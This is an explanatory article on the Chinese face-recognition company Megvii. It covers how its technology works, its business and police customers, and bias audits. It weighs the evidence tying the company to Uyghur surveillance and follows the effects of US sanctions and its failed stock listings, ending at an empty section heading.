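# Megvii: facial recognition, US sanctions and AI governance

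## What is Megvii, and who uses its face recognition?

Megvii is an artificial intelligence company in Beijing that makes software and devices for analysing images. It started with face recognition, and its best-known product is Face++, an online platform that analyses faces in photographs sent by other companies' programs. It later added smart cameras, city-management software and warehouse robots. Its customers include banks, phone makers and police forces. In October 2019, the United States restricted exports to the company over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

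Megvii's founders, Yin Qi, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu, met in a highly selective undergraduate programme at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao started in 2005. In *From classmates to co-founders, Chinese AI champion Megvii started on campus*, the journalist Cortese reports that Yin had interned on face-recognition projects at Microsoft's Asian research laboratory since his second year, Tang coached China's informatics Olympiad team for seven years, and Yang won an Olympiad gold medal in 2010. According to the South China Morning Post's *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war*, the company traces its origin to a social app with face recognition that the three wrote for fun. The app did well enough that they founded Megvii in October 2011, with Yin as chief executive.

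Face++ opened a year later. It let developers add face detection to their apps without training a model, because the detection ran on Megvii's servers. By 2018, more than 300,000 developers were using the platform, according to Fortune's *In China, facial recognition tech is watching you* (2018). Megvii's first product to earn revenue was FaceID, an identity check it launched in 2015.

### How the software recognises a face

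Most modern face recognition uses the same four steps. A neural network finds each face in the image and draws a box around it. A second network locates fixed points inside the box, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates and scales the picture until those points sit in standard positions. Without this alignment, a tilted head could look like a different person. Megvii's own alignment method, GridFace, straightens a face by learning local geometric transformations.

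A deeper network then turns the aligned face into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. No single number represents a nameable feature, such as the width of the nose. Engineers train the network on photographs of many people, adjusting it until vectors from two pictures of the same person point in nearly the same direction and vectors from pictures of different people point in different directions. Finally, the system compares two vectors x and y, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, x·y / (|x||y|), and declares a match if the result is above a threshold chosen by whoever runs the system. With a higher threshold, the system matches fewer strangers to each other but rejects more people who are who they say they are.

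The risk of a false match depends on how many comparisons the system makes. Face verification (1:1) compares one face with one stored picture, as when a phone unlocks or a bank checks a selfie against an identity card. Face identification (1:N) compares one face with every picture in a database of N people. If two strangers wrongly match with probability f, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a search is 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f at one in a million, a 1:1 check wrongly accepts a stranger once in a million attempts, while a search through a million strangers' faces produces at least one false match about 63% of the time. At the same f, a camera that checks 50,000 passers-by a day against a watchlist of 10,000 makes 500 million comparisons and raises about 500 false alarms daily. A system that works very well for unlocking phones can therefore still send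 police after the wrong people, unless the operator raises the match threshold and accepts that the system will miss more true matches.

The two uses also differ in what the person in front of the camera knows. Someone unlocking a phone has stored the reference picture and is asking for the check, while someone walking down a street has not stored a picture or asked to be checked. The operator needs only a camera and a database of faces, and a state that issues identity cards already has the database. The chief executive of Yitu, one of Megvii's rivals, boasted in Biometric Update's *Yitu Technologies AI powers massive facial recognition capabilities* that its machines could pick a person out of at least 2 billion within seconds. In China the search is often part of a larger surveillance system. Mozur and Krolik (2019), in *A Surveillance Net Blankets China’s Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers*,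 described authorities combining face-recognition cameras with phone scanners and databases of faces and fingerprints.

Attribute analysis software estimates a trait, such as age, sex or ethnicity, from the image. It does no matching and doesn't need to identify the person.

### From phones to cities

Megvii's early paying customers mostly wanted 1:1 checks. Banks, online lenders and ride-hailing companies bought FaceID to confirm that a new user was a real person with a matching identity document. The number of FaceID customers rose from 128 in 2017 to 1,044 in 2018, according to AVCJ's *PE-backed Chinese AI player Megvii files for HK IPO*, an account of Megvii's August 2019 Hong Kong prospectus. The other large group was phone makers, including Xiaomi, Vivo and Lenovo. One market research firm estimated that Megvii's software ran on over 70% of the Android phones with face recognition made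 in China in 2018.

Alipay, the payment app of Alibaba's affiliate Ant, said in June 2019 that it no longer used Face++, though older accounts still list it as a customer. An update to the South China Morning Post's *Why one of China's largest facial recognition companies faces a US ban* (2019) records the statement, and Cortese's article carries a similar correction. Ant itself remained a large shareholder in Megvii.

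By then phones and payments were no longer Megvii's main business. In 2016 mobile phone products brought in 73% of revenue, and City IoT, Megvii's name for its cameras and software for public security, traffic and city management, brought in about 27%. In 2018 the phone share was 18.9% and City IoT's was 74%. City IoT's share was similar in the first half of 2019, when its sales rose 270% to 694.8 million yuan, the Taipei Times (2019) reported, out of total revenue of about 949 million. Only 4.9% of revenue in that half-year came from outside mainland China, according to The Irish Times' *Megvii Tech eyes Hong Kong IPO valued at $1bn*.

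The Hong Kong prospectus put 2018 revenue at 1.43 billion yuan, but Megvii's *首次公开发行存托凭证并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2021), the prospectus for a later attempt to list in Shanghai, put it at 854 million. The Shanghai exchange asked about the difference, and Megvii's written reply, *审核中心意见落实函回复*, attributed it to a change in accounting policy for revenue. The 74% share comes from the older accounts, so it is a better guide to the direction of the business than to its exact make-up.

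The Shanghai prospectus describes Kunlun, Megvii's operating system for cities, which connects cameras and other devices from several manufacturers and turns their footage into structured records of people, vehicles and events. Users can search the records, cross-match one set against another and group those that seem to belong together. The system uses the results to build digital models of individual people and vehicles. For faces, it combines 1:N identification with stored records of earlier sightings. Single contracts can be large. At the end of 2020, Megvii was still owed about 285 million yuan from one sale, for a data-centre park in the city of Liaocheng. Its total revenue that year was 1.39 billion yuan.

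Police are the most contentious users, and Megvii was open about its interest in them. Fortune quoted its aim of extending police powers to a point "beyond what is humanly possible." The extent of police use is harder to establish. The South China Morning Post wrote in 2019 that China's Ministry of Public Security had caught over 5,000 fugitives with the technology's help since 2016. Bloomberg reported about 10,000 arrests in more than 260 cities, according to AVCJ's *AI risk watching the watchers*. But Megvii told investors that its systems were in 112 cities in mid-2019, up from 30 in 2016. AVCJ pointed out that the numbers do not match. Megvii described its 112 cities as 38% of the national total, which implies a total of about 295. On that basis, Bloomberg's count would mean that police used Megvii's software in nearly nine out of ten Chinese cities.

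The gap may be due to how Megvii sells. Most City IoT customers are system integrators, firms that assemble equipment from several suppliers and install it for a government or a company. Megvii stated in the Hong Kong prospectus that it counts the integrator, "instead of the relevant end-user," as its customer, so its software could be in more cities than it counts. The two counts may also define a city differently, or the higher one may be wrong. The arrest figures call for some caution too, since suppliers in this market like to advertise arrests.

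### Owners and rivals

Megvii's early funding came from Chinese venture capital firms. Sinovation Ventures led the first round in 2013 and joined Qiming Venture Partners in a second round of $22 million the next year. A state-owned venture fund led a $460 million round in 2017. Other investors in that round included Ant, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn and South Korea's SK Group. In May 2019 Megvii raised $750 million at a valuation of $4 billion from investors including the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the Australian bank Macquarie and arms of two Chinese state banks.

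Ant became the largest outside shareholder, with 15.08%, followed by Alibaba's Taobao unit with 14.33%. The Shanghai prospectus puts the Chinese state's holding at 16.16%, a little more than is usually reported, because it counts a Bank of China vehicle as well as the state venture fund. AVCJ listed the venture fund at 11.33%.

None of these investors had voting control of the company. The founders' shares carry ten votes each on most questions, and everyone else's carry one. Yin, Tang and Yang held less than 17% of the shares but about 70% of the votes, and they had signed an agreement to act together. Alibaba and Ant together had about 12% of the votes, and the state shareholders had under 7%. But a government that is also a major buyer of city systems has ways to influence a supplier besides voting.

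Megvii's main rivals are SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk. Yicai Global's *Alibaba-Backed AI Unicorn Megvii Gets Go-Ahead for USD930 Million Shanghai IPO* calls the four the big names of Chinese machine vision, and Caixin Global's *Smart surveillance startup applies for Hong Kong IPO* (2019) notes that all four have supplied police departments. SenseTime, which grew out of a research project at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, was the most valuable of them in 2018, at $4.5 billion or more. CloudWalk, a state-backed company in Guangzhou, became the largest AI supplier to Chinese banks. It has also helped police arrest 10,000 people, according to the South China Morning Post's *This state-backed AI unicorn has helped Chinese police arrest 10,000 criminals*.

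### The research arm

Megvii also has a reputation among computer scientists for serious research, which owes little to its police work. At the end of 2020, 1,345 of its 2,899 employees worked in research and product development. Jian Sun, its chief scientist from 2016 until his death in 2022, ran the research side, which Megvii describes as four institutes. Sun came from Microsoft, where he had co-written the 2015 paper on ResNet, one of the most widely used neural-network designs. ResNet made very deep networks easier to train by adding each block's input to its output, so that the block has to learn only a correction. Megvii built variants of ResNet into FaceID, Face++ and Kunlun. ShuffleNet, which Megvii's researchers published in 2017, reduces computation by splitting a layer's channels into groups, then shuffles the channels so that information still crosses between groups. That makes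 it suitable for phones and cameras, and Megvii uses it in both.

Two later designs found many users outside the company. YOLOX (2021) finds and labels the objects in an image in a single pass, fast enough for video. RepVGG (2021) trains with several parallel branches, then merges them into one plain stack of layers, which runs faster. Megvii's researchers also published datasets. Objects365 has, by the company's count, 2 million images with 30 million hand-drawn boxes around 365 kinds of object. CrowdHuman contains pictures of crowds, with around 23 people in each, for training software to detect people who partly hide one another. In COCO, an annual contest in recognising everyday objects, a Megvii team came first in three of four main categories in 2017, ahead of Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The company won the object-detection contest three years running.

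### What outsiders found in the software and the data

A system can win a competition with a high average score and still do badly on some groups of people. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well three commercial systems, from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, could tell whether a face was a man's or a woman's. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled by sex and by a dermatologists' scale of skin type, and compared error rates across the four resulting groups. Megvii's Face++ classified 90% of the faces correctly overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women, compared with 6% of lighter-skinned women, 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 0.7% of darker-skinned men. The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* reported that IBM's system did about as badly on darker-skinned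 women and Microsoft's did somewhat better, with an error rate of 20.8%.

In a 2019 follow-up audit, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini ran the same photographs through newer versions. All three companies had improved, Megvii the most. *The unseen Black faces of AI algorithms* reports that the Face++ error on darker-skinned women fell by 30.4 points, which would leave it at about 4%. Public embarrassment seems to have worked, but the companies now knew which test they would face, and progress on one set of photographs may not carry over to others. *Two-Face* (2021), a later audit on different pictures, still measured accuracy gaps between men and women of 12.9 and 19.2 points for Face++ on two test sets, while Microsoft's system had no gap on either. Repeating the original test to settle the matter would be difficult, because the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of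 Gender Shades* says the group has stopped distributing the photographs, many of which European privacy law now protects. All three audits test attribute analysis and do not measure how often Face++ confuses one person with another, which is the error that matters for a watchlist.

The artist Adam Harvey and the programmer Jules LaPlace also raised privacy concerns in MegaPixels, a project that traced who was using public collections of face images. They found papers by Megvii researchers that used two datasets whose subjects had not consented. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of about 10 million photographs of nearly 100,000 people, taken from the web. It was meant to contain celebrities, but it included journalists and activists. Duke MTMC was footage of more than 2,000 people, most of them students, from eight cameras on the campus of Duke University in North Carolina. Both were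 standard research datasets at the time, used by academic groups and companies in many countries. A citation in a paper does not prove that Megvii trained a product on the images. However, one of the papers, from 2017, described a system for following people from camera to camera, which is close to what a city's police would want from a camera network.

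## What evidence ties Megvii to the surveillance of Uyghurs?

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in north-western China. Since late 2016 the Chinese government has detained Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims there in large numbers, restricted their movements and suppressed their religion. The Human Rights Watch report *China’s Algorithms of Repression* cites credible estimates that camps there hold up to one million people. Beijing describes the camps as vocational training centres.

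Megvii's role in the surveillance of Uyghurs is less certain than many news stories suggest. One document gives good evidence that its software had a function for picking out Uyghur faces in early 2018, and Megvii has acknowledged some business in Xinjiang. There is much less evidence that police used the software to find Uyghurs, and the May 2019 accusation that started the controversy was wrong.

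### The police app

The accusation concerned the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the data system at the centre of police surveillance in Xinjiang. It combines information from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits, and picks out people for officers to investigate. It can flag someone for reasons as trivial as using more electricity than normal, driving a car registered to somebody else, or having a relative who has just got a new phone number. Officers receive these cases on a mobile app, question the person and enter what they learn.

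Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers read the code and rebuilt some of the screens. They had no username or password and did not connect to the IJOP servers, so they could not always tell whether the code they found ran.

That is probably why Human Rights Watch mistakenly reported on 2 May 2019 that the app used Face++ to check people's faces against their identity photographs and to compare the pictures on two documents. Megvii had told the organisation a day earlier that it had no relationship with IJOP. It did have one with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned military contractor behind the system. A CETC subsidiary developed the app. According to the Press Herald, Megvii told reporters that CETC held a Face++ licence for e-government services,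 such as paying bills or unlocking a mobile device. Megvii added that it had no access to IJOP or to the national identity database.

Human Rights Watch first added a note to its report, quoted by the South China Morning Post, saying that someone might have left the Face++ code in the app without ever deploying it. On 27 May, Megvii reported that its access logs showed no active use of the Face++ account in the code. Face++ runs on Megvii's own servers, so a working request from the app should have left a trace there. Human Rights Watch did its own check and confirmed that the code was inoperable. In June it corrected the report, writing that Face++ "seems not to have collaborated" in the version it had examined. It also stopped naming Megvii in its recommendations. Bloomberg's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police* noted that the organisation stood by those recommendations,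 which it considered relevant to any company providing public security technology in Xinjiang.

The second check matters because Megvii's logs were the company's own evidence about itself. The correction also changed the code's reported purpose. The code was in the log-in function, so if it had worked, it would presumably have verified the officer opening the app. The app does compare residents' faces with their identity photographs, but the corrected report does not attribute that function to Megvii.

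Nobody has publicly explained how a Face++ account got into a police app. An obvious guess is that it came through CETC's licence. The correction covers only one version of the IJOP app, from November 2017. Human Rights Watch never saw the central system, which takes in footage from face-recognition cameras, and the app provides no evidence of whether any of those cameras use Megvii's software.

### Business in Xinjiang

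Megvii was already looking for police customers in Xinjiang in August 2017, when it exhibited at a security fair in Urumqi, the region's capital. The fair doubled as Xinjiang's annual show of police and counter-terrorism equipment. In *Face++ shows the technology of facial recognition*, Sun (2017) described the product on display as a camera, a screen and a host computer that stored a person's facial features the first time they faced the camera.

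In *ChinAI Newsletter #11*, Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford who translated Chinese writing on AI, wrote that Megvii had "apparently" become an official technical support unit of Xinjiang's Public Security Video Laboratory. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *East Turkestan Transformed Into the Testing Ground for the Security State* (2017) says the regional police set up this laboratory with the local quality-control authority to test video analysis for "maintaining stability". That report names a different company, Haiyun Data, as a support unit and does not mention Megvii. Both accounts could be true, since a laboratory can have several support units.

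Ding cautioned that it is hard to tell what happens at trade shows. More than 650 companies from over 30 countries attended this one, including some from the United States, so having a stand there shows little more than an interest in selling. A support role at the laboratory would be stronger evidence, because the laboratory existed to test software for Xinjiang's police. But the title could mean anything from having engineers on site to a purely nominal role, and Ding qualified the claim with "apparently", so even the title is uncertain.

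Megvii itself provided better evidence of sales. When it protested against the US export restrictions in October 2019, it told Fortune (2019) that projects in Xinjiang had brought in around 1% of its revenue in 2018 and nothing in the first half of 2019. Based on the revenue in its Hong Kong prospectus, 1% would be about 14 million yuan. Megvii was trying to show how little business it did there, but it also confirmed that it had earned money in Xinjiang during the mass detentions.

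The figure doesn't show what the projects were or who paid for them. They could have been police camera systems, bank identity checks or both. Megvii sells most of its city systems through integrators, so the total may also miss software that another firm installed in Xinjiang. The drop to zero may mean Megvii chose to leave, or just that no project produced revenue in those six months. SenseTime, its larger rival, made a clearer exit in April 2019, when it sold its 51% stake in a "smart policing" joint venture in the region.

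Yin Qi, Megvii's chief executive, gave a vague answer when the South China Morning Post asked him about Xinjiang in 2019: "technology is definitely not to blame, definitely someone should be responsible". The company said it required clients not to use its products for illegal purposes, including infringing human rights. This requirement offers limited protection when the client is a police force, because the police have a large say in what counts as illegal. Megvii also said it did not host its customers' data, which would make it hard for the company to detect misuse.

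### Police demand for Uyghur recognition

The evidence so far does not show software sorting people by ethnicity, but the New York Times alleged this in April 2019. Times reporter Paul Mozur described a system of facial recognition cameras used to look for Uyghurs by their appearance and record their movements. The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019), a summary of the article, reports that the newspaper spoke to five people with direct knowledge of the systems and reviewed police databases, procurement documents and suppliers' advertising. It named five companies that worked on the technology: Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu, CloudWalk and Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras.

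The article reported that police software in Sanmenxia, a city in central China far from Xinjiang, checked whether residents were Uyghur 500,000 times in a single month. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since 2018. But the summary does not connect Megvii's software to Sanmenxia or to any other named place. Megvii told the South China Morning Post that year that its products were designed to "match identities of individuals to a given database", not to label ethnic groups.

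IPVM, a US research and news organisation that covers the video surveillance industry, also found 12 government projects from 2018 and 2019 that required Uyghur analytics. The buyers included the police of Gansu province, the police of Beijing's Chaoyang district and a court in the southern city of Yulin. It is unclear from the project documents who supplied the software.

The requirement to identify Uyghurs may have come from China's central government. In December 2017 IPVM found a draft standard from the Ministry of Public Security under which face-recognition systems should sort faces into "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur". The ministry never published that draft, but a related standard from the same year includes "ethnicity" and "skin color" without specifying any group. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), an expert report by IPVM's government director, notes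 that these standards officially only recommend the feature, but quotes a supplier of the standards who advises treating "recommended" as mandatory. A company that wanted police contracts in 2018 therefore had a commercial reason to offer the function.

### How an ethnicity alarm works

An ethnicity alarm combines attribute analysis with an alert. The system finds a face in the video and passes it to an attribute classifier, a neural network trained on faces labelled by ethnicity. The classifier scores how closely the face resembles those labelled Uyghur, say from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, the system labels the face Uyghur and sends the operator an alert, usually with the picture, time and place. It can also store the label, so that police can later search for every face with that label.

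Healy stresses that a Uyghur classifier is a separate product from face recognition. He estimates that developers need thousands of Uyghur faces to train one, and that collecting and labelling them probably takes thousands of hours. They can save some effort by training a small classifier on the vectors that a recognition network already produces, but they still need the labels. So a company is unlikely to build one by accident.

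The alarm's usefulness depends heavily on where the camera is. Suppose the system detects 95% of Uyghurs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 100,000 people walk past a camera in an eastern city and 100 of them are Uyghur, the system flags 95 Uyghurs and 999 other people, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is correct. In a town where half the passers-by are Uyghur, about 99% of alarms would be correct.

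Those error rates are optimistic, since the ministry's draft standard required only 70% accuracy. If that means 70% for both groups, the camera in the eastern city would flag 70 Uyghurs and 29,970 other people. According to IPVM, Hikvision advertised at least 90% accuracy for a camera that could label people as Uyghur or Han, China's majority ethnic group. John Honovich, IPVM's president, doubted that ethnic recognition is accurate even in perfect conditions, let alone with the poor light, long distances and bad angles of street cameras.

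An inaccurate alarm can still do harm, because police can run every flagged face through a 1:N search of identity records, which state a person's ethnicity, and discard the mistakes. In the first example, the alarm cuts the number of faces to check from 100,000 to 1,094. A correct alarm is also more dangerous than an error for a Uyghur who is only passing through.

### The Huawei test

In December 2020 IPVM and the Washington Post published the most direct evidence against Megvii. Through a Google search, IPVM had found a report that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had marked confidential but hosted on its European website. The report, dated 8 January 2018, records an interoperability test, which checked whether Huawei's and Megvii's products worked together. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) reports that Huawei provided the cameras, servers, storage, network equipment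 and cloud platform, and Megvii provided the face-recognition software. The system ran on Nvidia Tesla P4 chips.

The report lists dozens of "basic functions of Megvii's facial recognition system" that Huawei had verified. One was a "Uyghur alert", which the testers marked as passed. Separately, under face attribute analysis, they also passed the software's ability to determine ethnicity. According to The Standard's *Huawei and Megvii tested software to alert police to Uighurs report says*, Honovich told CNBC that Megvii's software would generate the alarm and send it to Huawei's system, where police or other monitors could review it and respond.

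Huawei answered that the report was "simply a test" and that the system had "not seen real-world application". It said it supplied only general-purpose products for such tests and no custom algorithms. IPVM asked how Huawei could be sure nobody had used the system, but published no answer. Huawei deleted the document. Megvii repeated that its products were "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups" and would not discuss the document on the record. Neither company denied the document was genuine.

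If Huawei wrote no algorithms, as it says in its defence, the alert must have come from Megvii's side. Megvii's statement that its product was not "designed" to label ethnic groups does not rule out an ethnic label, because a product with dozens of functions can include one without being designed for that purpose. The separate pass for ethnicity, under attribute analysis, makes it hard to argue that the alert relied on a watchlist of known individuals and not on anyone's appearance. A watchlist would fit Megvii's claim that it only matches faces to a database, but a watchlist of Uyghurs would still be hard to defend.

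The timing also fits the police demand. The test took place within weeks of IPVM's discovery of the ministry's draft standard, and the Gansu police project also dates from January 2018. This does not prove that Megvii built the function to meet the standard, but its inclusion in a list of "basic" functions suggests that the testers saw nothing unusual in it.

The report does not mention any customer or place, and what happened after the test is unknown. Huawei's online marketplace offered a Megvii face-recognition product, with a note that the two firms had completed interoperability testing. ID Tech Wire reported that the firms had since announced three commercial surveillance systems, but it was unclear how these related to the tested system. A later product may or may not have kept the Uyghur alert.

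Most of the public fallout affected Huawei, the better-known company. The French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with the company, and its vice-president of communications in Denmark resigned because he could not explain the alarms. China's Foreign Ministry called the story "purely slander". The US State Department later mentioned the media reports about Huawei, Megvii and Hikvision in its annual human rights report. This gave the story more weight but added no new evidence.

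### The patent filings

A month later, IPVM and the BBC reported on a group of Chinese patent filings that mentioned ethnicity. In June 2019, Megvii had applied for a patent on a system with an "ethnicity classification" that sorted people as Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur or unknown. According to a line Healy quotes from the application, the system could connect directly to face recognition already built by "the public security organ", meaning the police. This makes it hard to read the categories as an abstract example.

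Megvii told CNN that the wording was "open to misunderstanding" and that it would withdraw the application, according to *China's Huawei backtracks after filing for patent to identify Uyghur faces*, a report carried by KION. It also went further than it had a month before, saying that it had not developed any "racial or ethnic labelling solutions" and would not develop or sell them in future. This is hard to reconcile with the Huawei report, in which a Megvii system passes a test of such a function.

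A second filing also referred to Uyghurs. Biometric Update's *Huawei, Megvii, SenseTime patents describing biometric ethnicity detection, tracking revealed* reports that Megvii defended it by saying it predated the AI ethics code the company adopted in mid-2019. Megvii thereby implied that the filing would not have fitted the code. This defence also makes the date of the other application relevant, because Megvii submitted it about a month before publishing its ethics principles.

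It is not clear whether Megvii withdrew the patent application as it had promised. The reports of January 2021 mention only its intention to do so, and Healy did not mention a withdrawal when he described the application to the Uyghur Tribunal that August. Withdrawing the application would have ended Megvii's claim to legal protection but would not have prevented it from building the system.

Patent filings are weaker evidence than the test report. Companies apply for patents on things they never make, and lawyers tend to list every variation they can think of. Huawei, SenseTime and others had filed similar descriptions, and SenseTime said its reference to Uyghurs was one example among several attributes. Megvii's filings still show that someone at the company considered Uyghur a useful category for a police system, and wrote it down a year and a half after the Huawei test.

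### Capability, sale and deployment

The Huawei report is the strongest evidence of capability. Its writers did not expect outsiders to read it and had no obvious reason to invent a function. Megvii's revenue statement is the second strongest piece of evidence overall. There is little reason to doubt the sales in Xinjiang, since the company itself admitted them, but the statement does not connect them to ethnic recognition. The New York Times report bears on that connection because it treats Megvii as one of the firms behind the technology that police were buying. It ranks third because its sources are anonymous and the published accounts attribute no particular installation to Megvii. The patents are some further evidence of capability, and the laboratory role is slight evidence of police ties. The IJOP app should no longer count against the company.

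The evidence is weakest on whether Megvii's technology was deployed against Uyghurs. Researchers have found contracts for other companies, but a similar record is missing for Megvii. Healy cites a $46 million Hikvision contract in Xinjiang's Moyu County, which required face-recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques, and nearly $1 billion in Xinjiang contracts for its competitor Dahua. His section on Megvii contains only the Huawei test and the patents. Later reporting has also concentrated on the camera makers. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023), for instance, is about Hikvision's sales, not Megvii's.

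This difference may partly reflect how the companies sell. Hikvision and Dahua sign large contracts in their own names, while Megvii's software often reaches the police as part of an integrator's system, so tender documents may never mention it. Charles Rollet, an IPVM researcher, argued that any Chinese face-recognition company with police customers "is going to have" Uyghur-detecting analytics. Asher-Schapiro's *Chinese tech patents tools that can detect, track Uighurs* reported this view in similar words. Given the tenders and the Huawei test, it is quite likely that some police force used Megvii's version. But that is an inference from how the market worked, and confirming it would take a contract, a user manual or a police database with Megvii's name on it.

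## What did the US restrictions do to Megvii?

The United States placed Megvii on three lists between 2019 and 2024. The Entity List restricts what the company can buy, the Treasury's list restricts trading in its shares, and the Defense Department's list restricts its business with the US military. These sanctions hurt Megvii, mainly by making American chips harder to get, and people often blame them for how much the company has shrunk since 2019. But Megvii was already losing large sums before the sanctions began, and rivals under the same sanctions still listed on stock exchanges.

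### The Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security put Megvii on the Entity List through a rule, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), that took effect on 9 October 2019. The rule added 28 organisations: Xinjiang's regional police headquarters, 18 local police bureaus, a police college and eight companies, including Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu, Hikvision and Dahua. The Bureau said the police bodies were taking part in "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, and that the companies were enabling it.

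A committee of officials from several departments decides which organisations go on the list. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation is acting against US interests. The published rule does not give those facts for any of the companies, so it adds little to the evidence on Megvii's role in Xinjiang.

Anyone who wants to send Megvii an item covered by US export rules now needs a licence. The rules cover goods, software and technology located in the United States, American-made items anywhere, and many foreign-made items that contain enough controlled American parts or depend on certain American technology. Even ordinary office equipment can be covered. German and Taiwanese suppliers also need a licence, as does a distributor in China reselling goods it already holds. In most cases, the Commerce Department presumes it will refuse the application.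 It decides case by case only for a narrow group of products, mainly protective gear and detection equipment, which Megvii has little reason to buy.

The rule did not stop Americans from buying Megvii's products or investing in the company. Megvii could also keep using American open-source tools, because software that anyone can download freely is mostly outside the export rules. Renting time on chips in someone else's data centre generally did not count as an export either.

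The law firm Baker McKenzie (2019) noted that this appeared to be the first time the department had used the list against companies over human rights violations that did not otherwise involve items covered by US export rules. The government did not have to show that Megvii had misused an American product.

When rumours spread in May 2019 that the US would blacklist Megvii, the company announced that it had received no official notice, according to EqualOcean, a Chinese business research firm. After the US blacklisted it in October, Megvii protested, pointing to how little it earned in Xinjiang.

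### The Treasury and Defense Department lists

In December 2021 the Treasury added Megvii and seven other Chinese technology firms to its Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies (NS-CMIC) List. Despite the name, a company can be on the list without military ties. President Biden had signed an executive order that June extending the list to China's surveillance technology sector, and Megvii was added on that basis.

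The order forbids US persons to buy or sell a listed company's publicly traded securities, or funds and derivatives designed to give exposure to them. US persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone in the United States. They may still buy the company's products and own its private shares.

The Treasury's ban applied only to publicly traded shares, and Megvii had none, though the order is often described as a ban on all US investment in the company. If Megvii had gone public as it planned, Americans could not have bought the shares. An American fund that already held some might have been unable to sell them, since the order gave investors only a year to do so.

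The claim is closer to the truth today because separate Treasury rules have barred Americans from many new private investments in Chinese AI developers since January 2025. The rules cover firms that build AI for mass surveillance, and they are stricter for companies already on the Entity List or the NS-CMIC List.

In January 2024, the Defense Department added Megvii to its Section 1260H list, named after a section of a 2021 defence law. The list identifies what the department considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Being listed mainly hurts a company's reputation and does not stop private American firms or investors from dealing with it. But under penalties added by Congress, the department may not sign contracts with listed companies from June 2026 or buy their products through others from June 2027.

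In January 2025, before those penalties could affect Megvii, the department removed it and five other companies, saying they no longer met the criteria. Megvii still appears to be on the other two lists. Leaving the Entity List is difficult because the committee can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote.

### Hong Kong

Megvii applied to list in Hong Kong in August 2019 and was expected to raise between $500 million and $1 billion, according to *Chinese A.I. Startup Megvii Files for an IPO in Hong Kong* (Elegant, 2019). The plan was in some doubt even before the Entity List rule. EqualOcean reported that bankers and investors had told the Financial Times that Megvii was reconsidering because of disappointing AI stocks and trade tension. Hong Kong was also in its twelfth week of mass protests when Megvii filed.

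The US blacklisted Megvii six weeks later. Goldman Sachs, one of the banks arranging the share sale, said it was reviewing its involvement. But GlobalCapital's *US blacklisted-Megvii wins approval for Hong Kong IPO* reported, citing two people close to the deal, that the exchange had approved the IPO.

Megvii did not use the approval before its application lapsed in February 2020, and it did not file again. According to The Standard's *Megvii denies giving up on HK but eyeing Star*, the company denied abandoning Hong Kong but was also discussing Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies.

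In July 2020 Yin Qi, then chief executive, said Megvii would suspend its listing plans because its cash flow was sound, EqualOcean reported. That explanation is doubtful, since Megvii started preparing a Shanghai listing six months later. More likely, it could not get the price it wanted from investors who had to weigh US sanctions and, by February 2020, a pandemic.

### Shanghai

Megvii applied in January 2021 to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, hoping to raise about $930 million. The exchange's listing committee approved the application that September. The national securities regulator then had to register the offering, which usually takes weeks or months. Megvii waited 38 months and withdrew its application in November 2024.

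The regulator gave no public reason for the delay. US sanctions are an unlikely cause, because CloudWalk went public on the same market in May 2022 while on both the Entity List and the NS-CMIC List. American investors also matter much less in Shanghai than in Hong Kong. Megvii's structure could have slowed the application, because it was more complicated than most applicants', with a parent company in the Cayman Islands and extra votes for its founders. China was also tightening its rules on personal data at the time, which could have added to the delay.

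Megvii was still waiting to list when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and investors moved their money to companies building large language models. Megvii could not raise money from the public, and a company cannot easily change its business during registration without reopening questions the exchange has already settled.

### Layoffs and a departing investor

Megvii laid off workers in several departments in 2022. The South China Morning Post reported a new round in October, the month Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China. Judging by the timing, the layoffs could have resulted from the sanctions, which is the usual explanation, or from the delay in Megvii's planned Shanghai listing, since the company had by then waited more than a year for that money.

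The New York Times reported in February 2024 that GGV Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm that had backed Megvii, had announced plans to sell its stake. None of the three lists required the sale, since the shares were private. But a committee of the US House of Representatives had been investigating GGV and other venture firms over their Chinese holdings since July 2023. A future listing in Shanghai could also have left GGV with shares it was not allowed to sell. The lists probably influenced GGV's decision more by making Megvii embarrassing to own than through their prohibitions.

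### MegEngine and the chips beneath it

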